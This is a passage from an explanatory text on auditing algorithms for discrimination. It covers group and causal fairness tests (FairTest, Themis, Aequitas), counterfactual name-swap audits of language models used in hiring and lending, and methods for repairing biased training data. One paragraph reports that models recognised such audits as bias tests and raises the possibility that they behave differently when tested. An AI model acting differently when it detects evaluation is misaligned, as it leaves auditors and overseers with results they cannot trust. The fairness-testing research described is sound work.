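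The researchers suspected that older people's hospital visits were harder to predict, so they added the program's confidence in each prediction as an explanatory attribute. The link between age and error almost disappeared among high-confidence predictions but remained among low-confidence ones. They suggested that an insurer could adjust premiums automatically only where confidence was high, which would cover about half the people in the data. This would avoid basing premiums on the worst predictions but would probably leave out older people more often.

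In the third study, an image tagger gave five labels each to 1,405 photographs of Black people and 1,243 of white people. FairTest looked for the 35 labels most strongly associated with each race. On the held-out half of the photographs, the tagger applied "cattle" to 2% of those of Black people and almost none of those of white people, although none of the pictures with that label showed farm animals. It applied "person" to 96% of the photographs of Black people and 99% of those of white people. The researchers did not establish why. Testers would probably not have thought to check "cattle" in advance, which is a good reason to use an open-ended search.

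### A hiring audit from 2026

Some audits use subgroups that already exist. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined 4.2 million job applications that the company pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position recommended them or not based on how they played. Among applicants who gave their race, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applications. The ratio of these rates, 0.90, passes the four-fifths rule.

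Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because US guidelines apply job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact if it failed the rule and the gap was statistically significant. By that standard, 136 of 772 positions, or 17.6%, had adverse impact on Black applicants. After correcting for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%, they found adverse impact in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Combining the positions had hidden this gap, unlike at Berkeley, where combining the departments had created one.

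Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and the audit excluded positions where fewer than 30 had done so. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the adverse impact. The rates could also be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differ from those who didn't.

### What records cannot settle

Like the group measures, FairTest requires data on each person's protected attributes. If a developer lacks this data, Tramèr and colleagues suggest using census data or having a trusted outside auditor collect it. Holstege and colleagues tried to do without it in an audit of the Dutch agency that pays student grants. The agency had used students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' home to decide whom to check for wrongly claimed grants. The auditors had no individual data on migration background, so they clustered 214,599 students by these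 three attributes. They formed the clusters from 80% of the records and tested them on the rest.

In the worst-affected cluster, the agency had rated 49% of students as high-risk, compared with 14% of all other students. Based on national statistics, an estimated 41% of students in this cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other two clusters. But the risk scores and the clusters were based on the same attributes, so at least one cluster was almost certain to have high scores. The auditors could connect the high scores to migration background only because they had the national statistics.

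FairTest also relies on the developer wanting to find bias. A dishonest developer could withhold records that reveal it, or list enough explanatory attributes to make a gap between groups disappear.

Even complete and accurate records show only association. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency. For mid-salary jobs, the agency shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men. Employers set the requirements, agency staff chose the search terms and the shortlists, and a commercial platform filtered the candidates. The records contained no qualifications or work experience, and 24% did not list gender. Galdón-Clavell therefore does not attribute the gap to any single cause.

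A tester who can run the program can get closer to finding the cause of bias by changing one input at a time, as a tool called Themis does. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that invented profiles can miss bias that real records contain. Staples' pricing program did not use income, so changing only a fictional customer's income would have left the price the same. Poorer customers got the higher prices because they tended to live further from rival stores.

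## Test the program by changing its inputs

A tester who can run a program can check it for discrimination without records of past decisions. The tester can invent an applicant, run the program, change only the applicant's race and run it again. If the decision changes, race must be the cause, because everything else stayed the same. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a tool that generates these tests automatically and calculates how much a program discriminates.

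Themis works without the program's source code. It needs a runnable copy of the program and a schema that lists each input and its possible values. The values have to be categories, so the tester groups ages and incomes into brackets.

Software testers usually need an oracle, a source of right answers to compare outputs with. Nobody can say for certain whether an invented applicant deserves a loan, so a loan program has no obvious oracle. Themis doesn't need one because it only checks whether two outputs match, so it can generate and evaluate thousands of tests without human help. However, a program that refuses everyone gets a perfect score, because its outputs always match.

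### The group and causal scores

Themis generates applicants, with every combination of input values equally likely, and calculates the group discrimination score, which is the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates. The causal discrimination score is the share of combinations for which changing only the chosen attributes can change the program's output.

Suppose a loan program bases its decisions only on age and race, with purple and green standing in for real races. Half the applicants of each race are under 40.

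| | Under 40 | Over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | approved | refused |
| Green | refused | approved |

The program approves 50% of purple applicants and 50% of green applicants, so its group score for race is 0. But changing any applicant's race reverses the decision, so its causal score for race is 100%. As with the lender's intersecting groups, a tester using the group score would find the problem only by comparing groups defined by both race and age.

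The causal score can never be lower than the group score when the tester uses invented applicants. Suppose a tester runs the same 1,000 profiles twice, first marked as group A and then as group B. The program approves 620 as A and 340 as B, so the group score is 28%, the difference between the two approval rates. The program must have approved at least 280 profiles as A and refused them as B, so the causal score is at least 28%.

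This reasoning fails for real applicants, because real groups do not have matching profiles. The lender's classifier based on home district had a 60-point gap in selection rates, but its causal score for group membership is zero because group membership is not one of its inputs. The group score would show the gap if the tester gave Themis a realistic population instead of having it generate one, but this requires the same kind of data that FairTest needs.

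In *Themis*, Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018) demonstrate a later version of the tool on a ten-line loan program. The program approves green and orange applicants only if they earn more than $50,000. It approves applicants of other races unless they earn between $50,000 and $100,000. Race therefore changes the decision in two of the three income brackets, so the true causal score should be about 66.7%. Themis measured 66.9%. It also lists the pairs it found, such as an orange man whom the program approved and an otherwise identical blue man whom it refused. A developer can trace both runs through the code to see where they diverge.

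### Sampling and pruning

Running every possible input would take too long, so Themis samples. To estimate the causal score for race, it picks a random value for every input and runs the program. It then tries each other race in turn until the output changes or no races are left, and records whether the output changed. After a minimum number of inputs, it starts checking the margin of error:

margin = z√(p(1 − p)/r)

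Here p is the share of sampled inputs whose output changed, r is the number sampled, and z depends on the confidence the tester wants. Themis stops sampling when the margin of error falls below the tester's chosen limit. At 99% confidence z is 2.576, and the margin is widest when p is 0.5. A limit of 0.05 therefore requires at most 2.576² × 0.25/0.05², or 664 inputs. If p is 0.1, 239 are enough. Cutting the limit to 0.01 multiplies these numbers by 25. The causal score takes at least two runs per sampled input, and the group score needs a separate sample for each group.

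The stopping rule can miss rare discrimination. If no output has changed by the time Themis reaches its minimum sample, p is zero, the formula gives a margin of zero, and Themis stops sampling. With a minimum of 100 inputs, Themis would find no discrimination 37% of the time in a program that discriminates on 1% of inputs.

Themis also stores every result, because a run that tests for race bias may also be useful in testing for age bias. This caching matters most when the tester does not know which attributes to suspect and asks for every set of attributes whose score exceeds a threshold. A program with 13 inputs has 8,191 possible sets to check, and one with 20 has more than a million.

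Themis shortens this search by pruning: once a set of attributes exceeds the threshold, it skips every larger set that contains it, because adding attributes can never lower either score. The causal score can't fall because an applicant whose decision changes when the tester alters race still counts when the tester may alter race, age or both. For the group score, suppose the program approves 60% of purple applicants and 40% of green ones. When the tester splits each race by age, the purple rate is an average of the rates for younger and older purple applicants, so at least one of those rates must be 60% or more. Likewise, at least one green subgroup must have a rate of 40% or less. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is therefore still at least 20 points.

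### What Themis found

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 instances of eight systems, trained either on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 or on German data to predict credit risk. Twelve instances came from four methods designed to avoid discrimination by race or gender. The other eight instances were ordinary classifiers.

One decision tree, built to avoid gender discrimination, had a group score for gender of only 0.52% but a causal score of 11.27%, so it favoured men for some inputs and women for others, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the group score. Its causal score for race was 38.40%. A classifier built with a different method and trained to avoid racial discrimination had a causal score of 0.08% for race and 34.50% for gender. None of the eight ordinary classifiers scored above 3% for race or gender alone.

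Galhotra and colleagues conclude that the methods for avoiding discrimination were insufficient. This is true by the causal standard, but most of the methods aimed to equalize selection rates among real people. To do that, a model may have to use gender to offset other inputs that act as proxies for it, which raises its causal discrimination score. The results therefore partly reflect the conflict between group and individual fairness.

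Scores for several attributes together also need careful interpretation. One ordinary classifier had a causal score of 0.05% for race but 98.1% for race and country combined. An input counts toward the score if any combination of race and country changes its output, so the score tends to rise with the number of possible combinations.

In seven cases, the measured group score was higher than the causal score, which the theorem rules out for the true scores. The largest difference was between a group score of 8.90% and a causal score of 7.20%. Sampling error can explain this, since Galhotra and colleagues accepted a margin of 5 percentage points in their pruning experiment. The decision tree's causal score for race, for example, was 38.4% in one experiment and 36.6% in another. Chance also tends to inflate group scores, as it does when a tester compares many small groups. Sampling error can't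 explain the gap between an 11% causal score and a group score near zero, but scores of 1% and 2% are a poor basis for ranking programs.

Pruning reduced the number of tests by a mean factor of 2,849 for group scores and 148 for causal scores. A few very large reductions dominate these averages. For one program, the number of group tests fell from 7 million to 672, while another still needed 6.6 million out of 7.7 million. The geometric means, which extreme values affect less, are 151 and 26. Pruning helps most when a program discriminates heavily, because Themis then finds small sets of attributes above the threshold early.

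### Unrealistic people

The main objection to this method is that changing one attribute can create unrealistic inputs. The census data include both sex and family relationship, so changing a married man's sex produces a female "husband". The training data contained no one like this, so the classifier's output may mean little. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that restricting tests to realistic inputs can hide discrimination.

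Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024), in *FairLay-ML*, checked how often adjusting related inputs changes a test's result. They generated thousands of Themis-style tests on the census data, picked 100 at random and adjusted any related inputs by hand. One test concerned a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner. Changing only his sex switched the prediction from high income to low income, but when they also changed "husband" to "wife", the prediction stayed high.

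The simple test missed 27.5% of the cases that showed discrimination after adjustment and wrongly flagged 20.4% of those that showed none. These percentages match 14 cases out of 51 and 10 out of 49, so the test was wrong about a quarter of the time. But the errors nearly cancelled out, since the test would have flagged 47 cases when 51 were discriminatory. An overall score might therefore be roughly right even when many individual examples are wrong. This was one small sample from one dataset, and the researchers themselves judged what was realistic. When they asked students to construct realistic counterparts, the students disagreed about whether a separated person could still be a husband or wife.

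Some later tools are designed to avoid test inputs that describe impossible people. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) suggests adding rules, for example that nobody below a certain age is married. *Latent Imitator* (2023) describes a generator designed to produce inputs that are likely to occur in the population. Rules and generators can remove obviously unrealistic inputs, but they don't determine which other inputs should change along with race. If a tester also changes income, schooling and address, the test no longer measures the effect of race alone.

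*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) separates the routes by which a protected attribute can affect a résumé's score. The researchers generated 60,884 résumés from US population statistics, keeping the real correlations between sex, race, age, education, experience and home state. After language models had scored the résumés, they estimated how much of the difference between groups came through qualifications, how much through names and addresses, and how much directly from the protected attribute. In six of the 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute they tested, direct and indirect effects worked in opposite directions and left no clear overall gap.

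This avoids inputs that describe people who could not exist, but it requires extra assumptions. The researchers treated education and experience as legitimate reasons for a difference, which a court or an employer might dispute. They also assumed that first names depend only on sex and age, so race can't be inferred from a first name in their data. That could make the models look less sensitive to racial cues than they would be with real applicants.

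### Searching for discriminatory inputs

Random sampling measures discrimination well but is slow to find examples when they are rare. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presents Aequitas, a tool that searches for them. It relies on most models giving similar outputs for similar inputs. If changing one applicant's sex changes the decision, it will probably do so for nearly identical applicants too.

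Aequitas begins with a random search. If 1% of inputs are discriminatory, 500 random tries have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. Aequitas then takes each discriminatory input and moves an unprotected attribute, such as working hours, up or down by one step. It runs the program on the new input for both sexes, keeps the input if the outputs differ, and takes another step from there.

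The simplest version chooses these steps at random. A second version learns which direction works for each input. If increasing the hours keeps producing discriminatory cases, it becomes more likely to increase them again. The most sophisticated version also learns which inputs are most worth changing.

Udeshi and colleagues tested Aequitas on six classifiers that predicted income from census data. For a classifier designed to be fair, 70% of the inputs generated by the most sophisticated version of Aequitas were discriminatory, compared with 3.45% from random testing. Across all six classifiers, this version was on average 9.6 times as effective as random testing. Discriminatory inputs were still hard to find when they were rare. For an ordinary support vector machine, a type of classifier, the share rose only from 0.18% to 1.22%.

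The 70% figure describes the search and is a poor measure of how often the classifier discriminates. Udeshi and colleagues estimated from random samples that only 3.86% of all possible inputs were discriminatory. Testers should use the random estimate to report how much a program discriminates and the guided search to find examples for developers to debug.

Developers can also add the examples to the training data and retrain the model. This reduced the estimated share of discriminatory inputs by 43% on average, and from 0.48% to 0.027% for one decision tree. Udeshi and colleagues did not report whether the retrained models were still as accurate. Each new example also needs a label, so developers again need to know the right answer. Udeshi and colleagues suggest letting several classifiers vote on the label, but classifiers trained on the same biased data may agree on a biased one.

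Later work has improved different parts of the search. Ma, Tian and colleagues chose more varied starting points in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022). Models retrained on the resulting examples had 29% fewer discriminatory inputs left than models retrained using the best earlier method.

Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, first look for the ordinary input with the strongest causal link to the protected attribute. In census data, for instance, age may affect predictions together with marital status. Their tool, CausalFT, lets both differ between the two people in a pair and changes the remaining inputs as it searches. They combined it with six existing generators and found more discrimination in 1,209 of 1,296 cases, or 93%. Some of this improvement may come from CausalFT's looser definition of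 discrimination, because when a pair differs in both age and marital status, marital status alone may explain the different outputs.

### Testing language models

A language model takes free text, so testers have no fixed schema to sample inputs from. Most instead adapt a method from labour economics, in which researchers send employers matched applications under different names. When the model writes a reply instead of choosing yes or no, two replies with the same meaning will rarely match word for word. CAFFE, a framework from *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025), therefore compares the replies by meaning, and the tester sets in advance how similar they must be.

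Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite candidates to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, invited only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so its invitation rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White names. All 13 later models showed either no significant racial gap or one in favour of Black names. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

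The same counts give something close to a causal score. GPT-3.5-turbo's decision changed in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had a gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black names, but its decision changed in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. However, some decisions might change even between two names that suggest the same race. The tester would have to swap names within each race to find out how many. A single name can also suggest class or age, which is a reason to use many names per group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries, uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

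*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. Its 40,726 requests asked the models to rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions or rank four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference between groups after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names on a five-point scale, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points. The evidence is weaker for rankings in lending and triage, where the experiment could have missed gaps as large as those in earlier research.

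This study also shows how a test can affect its own result. When candidates were identical apart from their names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test about 89% of the time. A model that recognises a test might behave differently in real use. But the models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so they may have given ties simply because the applications were otherwise identical and the instructions allowed it. To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across many requests. Only 2% of the time did the models then mention, without being asked, that they were being tested. In these rankings, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.11 places, which is at least comparable to any effect the study found for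 race or gender.

Results also depend on which cues the tester changes. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills the same. They varied the name, title and pronouns, but also the wording, using terms such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models, most of them older, estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

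Keita and colleagues then used four of the models to test the cues separately on 300 résumés. With the wording held constant, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three models when they were prompted for an ordinary recruiter's view, but in only one when they were prompted for a senior expert's view. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. A preference for "decisive" over "empathetic" raises the same question as any other proxy, which is whether it counts as sex discrimination.

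The direction of the gap can also depend on the decision. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested invited women to interview slightly more often than men, while every model in the salary study valued men more highly. The two studies used different prompts and only some of the same models, but an employer who uses a model for both tasks would need to test it on each.

A test can reveal a failure without showing how to fix it. In ordinary software, a developer can often trace a failed test to a line of code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which reports on about 560,000 tests comparing related runs of three language models, warns that tracing a failure is much harder with a model. Developers can change the prompt or filter the output, but the cause may lie in billions of parameters and in training data they have never seen.

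## Repair the training data

An engineer can repair training data by changing labels, giving some records more weight than others, or altering inputs such as income. Developers of self-driving cars have been advised to keep such changes "minimally intrusive", but what that means depends on the method.

Suppose the hypothetical lender with 1,000 applicants trains a new classifier with repayment as the label. In group A, 360 of 600 people (60%) have positive labels, compared with 160 of 400 (40%) in group B. Across both groups, 52% of the labels are positive.

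### Relabelling

Relabelling changes some of the protected group's negative labels to positive, and the same number of the comparison group's positive labels to negative. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call this "massaging" the data. Changing labels in pairs keeps the number of positive labels the same, which matters to a lender that can afford only a limited number of loans.

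Each pair of changes lowers A's rate by 1/600 and raises B's by 1/400. The number of pairs needed to close the gap is therefore:

M = gap × (size of A × size of B) / total = 0.20 × (600 × 400) / 1,000 = 48

After 48 changes in each group, A has 312 positives out of 600 and B has 208 out of 400. Both rates are 52%.

To choose which labels to change, the engineer trains a preliminary model on the original records and uses it to score everyone. The engineer then changes the labels of the 48 defaulters in B with the highest scores and the 48 repayers in A with the lowest. These cases are nearest the boundary between the classes, where the model's predictions are least certain, so changing them should reduce accuracy the least. In Kamiran and Calders' example, an employer accepted four of five men and two of five women, so changing one label in each group makes the acceptance rates equal. They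 relabel the rejected woman with the highest score, 40%, and the accepted man with the lowest, 69%.

"Minimally intrusive" here means changing as few labels as possible while keeping the total number of positives fixed. If the total could change, the lender could close the gap with 80 changes instead of 96, by marking 80 of B's defaulters as repayers. Both groups would then have a repayment rate of 60%, but the records would contain 600 positives instead of 520.

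Kamiran and Calders describe an alternative that aims for consistent labels rather than the fewest changes. It compares each person with similar people inside and outside the protected group, changes the label if the two sets were treated very differently, and repeats this until the labels are consistent. They think a court would probably prefer the resulting dataset because it contains fewer cases of similar people getting different decisions, but they don't know whether it would produce a fairer classifier.

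### Reweighing and resampling

Reweighing leaves every label alone and changes how much each record counts in training. Each combination of group and label gets this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. For repayers in group B, the weight is 0.4 × 0.52 / 0.16, or 1.3.

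| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 360 | 0.87 | 312 |
| A, would default | 240 | 1.2 | 288 |
| B, would repay | 160 | 1.3 | 208 |
| B, would default | 240 | 0.8 | 192 |

Positive examples again make up 52% of each group's total weight. During training, misclassifying a repayer from B counts as 1.3 mistakes, and misclassifying a repayer from A counts as 0.87.

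Some learning algorithms can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also propose resampling. In the simplest version, the engineer draws records at random from each of the four combinations until their numbers match the weighted totals. In preferential sampling, the engineer adds and removes records near the boundary rather than at random. For the lender, the engineer would drop 48 of A's repayers and 48 of B's defaulters, and duplicate 48 of A's defaulters and 48 of B's repayers.

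### Results on census data

Kamiran and Calders tested these methods on 48,842 US census records, using sex as the protected attribute. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The share who did was 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. They changed only the training records and tested each classifier on unmodified records.

A decision tree trained on the original data had a gap of 16.48 points and was right 86.05% of the time. Deleting the sex column left the gap at 16.65 points. Preferential sampling cut it to 3.32 points and lowered accuracy to 84.3%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time, so the tree lost just under a fifth of its advantage over that rule. Preferential sampling cut the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11 for a classifier that classifies each person by the seven most similar records.

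Relabelling and preferential sampling generally offered a better balance of accuracy and fairness than reweighing or uniform sampling. They also worked best with classifiers that are sensitive to individual records. When Kamiran and Calders raised the number of similar records used for each prediction from 1 to 19, both the remaining gap and the accuracy rose. Averaging over many records makes a classifier less sensitive to noise, and a few dozen changed labels have much the same effect on it as noise.

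The accuracy figures measure agreement with the original labels. If those labels were biased, some of the lost accuracy would come from no longer reproducing the bias. This explanation is weak for the census data because income is a recorded fact, but it would be stronger for hiring decisions.

### Test whether the inputs reveal the group

Relabelling and reweighing don't change the inputs, so a classifier may still be able to infer a person's group from them. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) focuses on the inputs instead, because if nobody can predict group membership from them, no decision based on them can favour one group.

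They measure predictability with the balanced error rate, which is the average of two shares: the share of A that a predictor places in B, and the share of B that it places in A. Guessing at random gives 50%. Their theorem links this rate to the four-fifths rule. A dataset allows a classifier to fail the rule if and only if some predictor can identify the group with a balanced error rate of at most

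1/2 − β/8

where β is the share of the protected group that the classifier selects.

This is because a classifier's decisions can be used to guess each person's group, by placing everyone it approves in A and everyone it refuses in B. If the classifier only just fails, selecting a share β of B and 1.25β of A, the guess is wrong for β of B and for 1 − 1.25β of A, which averages to (1 − 0.25β)/2, or 1/2 − β/8. A classifier with a wider gap would give a better guess. The argument also works in reverse, because a lender could use a good predictor of group and approve everyone it places in A.

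To certify a dataset, a tester trains the best available predictor of group membership and checks that its average error across the two groups is above the limit. The hypothetical lender approved 34% of B, so its limit is 45.75%. Guessing that approved applicants belong to A and rejected applicants to B is wrong for 34% of B and 38% of A. The average error is 36%, which is below the limit, so the lender's data fail the test.

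A certificate depends on β, so it does not cover a lender that later becomes more selective. Suppose the best predictor has an error of 46%, just high enough to pass at the lender's current approval rate. A classifier that approved 10% of B and 18% of A would also have an error of 46%, (10 + 82)/2, but the ratio of its approval rates would be 0.56. Feldman and colleagues recommend using the lowest plausible β when it is uncertain, and a cautious tester should do the same if approval rates might fall.

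The certificate also holds only if the tester has found the best predictor. If a weak predictor fails to identify the group, a stronger one may still succeed. Feldman and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the same advances that let classifiers pick up subtle proxies also help testers detect them.

### Repair the inputs

If the data fail the test, Feldman and colleagues change the inputs but not the labels. For each numerical input, they rank people within their own group. They then give everyone at a given rank the median of the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, the median is the midpoint between the two values.

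Suppose five applicants from each of the lender's groups have the credit scores below.

| Rank within group | A | B | Full repair, both groups | Half repair, A | Half repair, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 620 | 560 | 590 | 605 | 575 |
| Second | 660 | 600 | 630 | 645 | 615 |
| Middle | 700 | 640 | 670 | 685 | 655 |
| Fourth | 740 | 680 | 710 | 725 | 695 |
| Highest | 780 | 720 | 750 | 765 | 735 |

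After full repair, both groups have scores from 590 to 750, and a score no longer gives any clue to a person's group. Half repair moves each score halfway to its repaired value, which cuts the difference at each rank from 60 points to 30. In general, for an amount of repair λ between 0 and 1:

new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

If the lender approved everyone scoring at least 660, it would approve four people from A and two from B on the original scores. It would approve three from A and two from B after half repair, and three from each group after full repair.

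Repair keeps the order of people within each group but can reverse the order of people from different groups. The applicant from A with 660 ranks above the one from B with 640. After full repair, their scores are 630 and 670, so the lender would now approve only the applicant from B. Texas applies a similar principle when it admits the top 10% of every high school class to the University of Texas, although it ranks students within each school, not within each racial group.

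Here "minimally intrusive" refers to how far the values move. Feldman and colleagues measure this with the earthmover distance, the average distance that values must move to turn one group's distribution into another's. For the ten applicants it is 60 points. The researchers show that the median distribution minimizes the total distance from all the groups. But with only two groups, more than one distribution does this. Raising all of B's scores by 60 and leaving A's alone takes the same total movement as moving each group by 30, so choosing the midpoint is a decision to share the adjustment equally.

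Feldman and colleagues tested the repair on three datasets, all of which failed the four-fifths rule at first and passed after enough repair. They measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the label, so 50% is no better than chance. On census income data, with sex as the protected attribute, full repair lowered usefulness only slightly, from about 74% to 72%. On 1,000 German credit records, with applicants split at age 25, it lowered usefulness from about 72% to 50%. The fully repaired credit records were therefore useless for judging credit risk, and a lender would need partial repair or another method.

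Repairing the census data for sex and race together reduced predictive performance about as much as repairing it for whichever of the two caused the larger loss alone. Feldman and colleagues suspect this was partly because the dataset was large enough to include plenty of people in every subgroup. Some partial repairs overcorrected, so the classifier favoured the protected group. The method works only on values with a natural order, so the researchers removed inputs without one before training.

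A later benchmark result does not show whether this repair works. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) reports that on census data the ratio of the groups' positive rates was 0.36 both before and after the repair, and concludes that the method has limited effect by itself. The benchmark calculated those rates from the labels, which this repair never changes, so the ratio would be the same however well the method worked.

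### Repair several columns together

Repairing one column at a time leaves group differences in how the columns combine. Suppose the lender records only whether income and debts are high or low. In group A, 50 people have high income and low debts, and 50 have low income and high debts. In group B, 50 people are high on both and 50 are low on both. Half of each group has a high income and half has high debts, so the repair changes nothing because each column already has the same distribution in both groups.

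But the two columns together identify every person's group. A lender that followed the ordinary rule of approving people with high income and low debts would approve half of A and nobody from B. Feldman and colleagues prove that their repair works for a single column and then apply it to each column in turn, but the proof does not extend to combinations of columns. Their certification test uses all the inputs at once, so it can detect this problem if the predictor can learn from such combinations.

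Optimal transport repairs whole records. It matches the records in one group with those in the other so that the total squared distance between matched records is as small as possible, then moves both records in each pair to a point between them. In the example, one of the matchings with the smallest total pairs people who have the same income but different debts. Moving each pair to the midpoint gives everyone medium debts. Half of each group now has a high income and half a low one, so the lender can't infer the group from the records, but it also loses all information about how people's debts differ.

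This method uses squared distances, so it has a single best meeting point even with two groups. If the lender weights the groups by size, the lowest credit scores in the earlier table, 620 for A and 560 for B, meet at 0.6 × 620 + 0.4 × 560, or 596. A's applicant loses 24 points and B's gains 36, so the smaller group's score changes more.

A matching covers only the records used to calculate it, which is a problem for a lender that receives new applications every day. Recalculating it with each new application added would be slow. In *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025) propose Extended Total Repair, which extends the original matching to new records.

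The extension has to preserve a property called cyclical monotonicity. This means that no set of people could reduce the total squared distance by exchanging their repaired values among themselves. With a single column, it amounts to keeping people in rank order. The method first gives each repaired record a constant, and sends a new record x to the repaired record r that has the highest value of

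x · r − constant

where x · r is the sum of the products of their matching columns. De-Diego and colleagues choose the constants so that every original record still goes to its own repaired version. This produces a map with sudden steps, where two almost identical applicants could end up far apart. The method then smooths the steps, using as much smoothing as it can without moving the original records from their repaired values.

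With 200 existing records in each group and one new record in each, recalculating the matching took 4.63 seconds and the new method took 0.016 seconds. With 40 new records in each group, the times were 7.42 and 0.17 seconds. These tests used a single column, where sorting the values would also be fast. The saving should matter more with many columns, but the tests did not cover that case.

The effect on fairness was less consistent. De-Diego and colleagues repaired the loan amount in the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, and trained three kinds of classifier. With the smoothed version, the ratio of the two age groups' approval rates rose from 0.78 to 0.93 for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, while accuracy fell from 75.7% to 73.7%. For a single decision tree, the ratio worsened from 0.89 to 0.79. The ratios varied by about 0.1 or more between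 test samples, so neither change is strong evidence by itself. The method assumes that new applicants come from the same population as the old ones.

To repair a new applicant's score, input repair requires the lender to know which group the applicant belongs to, a practical drawback that relabelling and reweighing avoid. Kamiran and Calders designed their methods to use the protected attribute only in training, because they think it is contradictory to use the attribute in decisions that are not supposed to depend on it.

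### Limit the change to each person

Even when the average change is small, one person's record can change a lot. *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) therefore sets a separate limit on the change for each kind of record. Its method can randomly change both inputs and labels, using probabilities calculated for each combination of group, inputs and label.

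The method looks for probabilities that meet three requirements:

- The groups' rates of positive labels must be close. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, no group's rate may exceed another's by more than 10%.
- For each kind of record, the expected size of the change must stay below a limit. The user decides how large each type of change is, and can make a drastic one so costly that it almost never happens.
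- The repaired dataset as a whole must stay as close as possible to the original.

Here "minimally intrusive" covers both the dataset as a whole and each person in it. The limit for each person is essential because without it, the method could replace every record with a random draw from the whole population. The dataset would keep its overall distribution and the groups would have equal rates, but no record would describe the person it belonged to. Other methods can fail in a similar way. When Oldfield and colleagues applied learned fair representations to the German credit data, the technique labelled all 1,000 applicants as good risks, which made the groups equal but the labels useless.

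Calmon and colleagues applied their method to about 5,000 records of defendants scored by COMPAS. The protected attributes were race and sex, and the inputs were age band, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. Changing a label from "reoffended" to "did not reoffend" carried a small penalty. The opposite change, or a shift of more than one band in age or prior offences, carried a penalty of 10,000.

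| Group | Labelled as reoffending, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

Calmon and colleagues had set a limit of 10% above the rate for white women, so the men's rate stopped falling at 40.4%. Most of the changes were to the records of young Black men. When the method did not change their labels, it often moved them from the under-25 age band to the next one.

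As a side effect, moving people between age bands raised the recorded reoffending rate among white men aged 25 to 45 with one to three prior offences. The method almost never changed a label to "reoffended", so the rise came from the change in who was in the group. An engineer who checks only the overall rates would miss this increase.

### Gaps that have an explanation

All the repairs described so far are meant to close the whole gap between groups. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, object that other attributes, such as education, may explain part of the gap. Removing that part can create a new difference in treatment between people who differ only by group.

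Suppose repayment in the lending example depends only on income. Group A has 400 people with high incomes and 200 with low incomes, while group B has 100 and 300. In both groups, 76% of people with high incomes would repay, as would 28% of those with low incomes. This gives the same totals as before, 360 repayers in A and 160 in B, so income explains the entire 20-point gap in repayment rates. Reweighing the records changes the rates as follows.

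| | Actual repayment rate | Rate after reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| A, high income | 76% | 70% |
| B, high income | 76% | 84% |
| A, low income | 28% | 22% |
| B, low income | 28% | 39% |

People with the same income now appear to repay at different rates depending on their group. If the lender accepted income as a legitimate reason for a difference, it could calculate the weights separately within each income band. Every weight would then be 1, so the data would not change.

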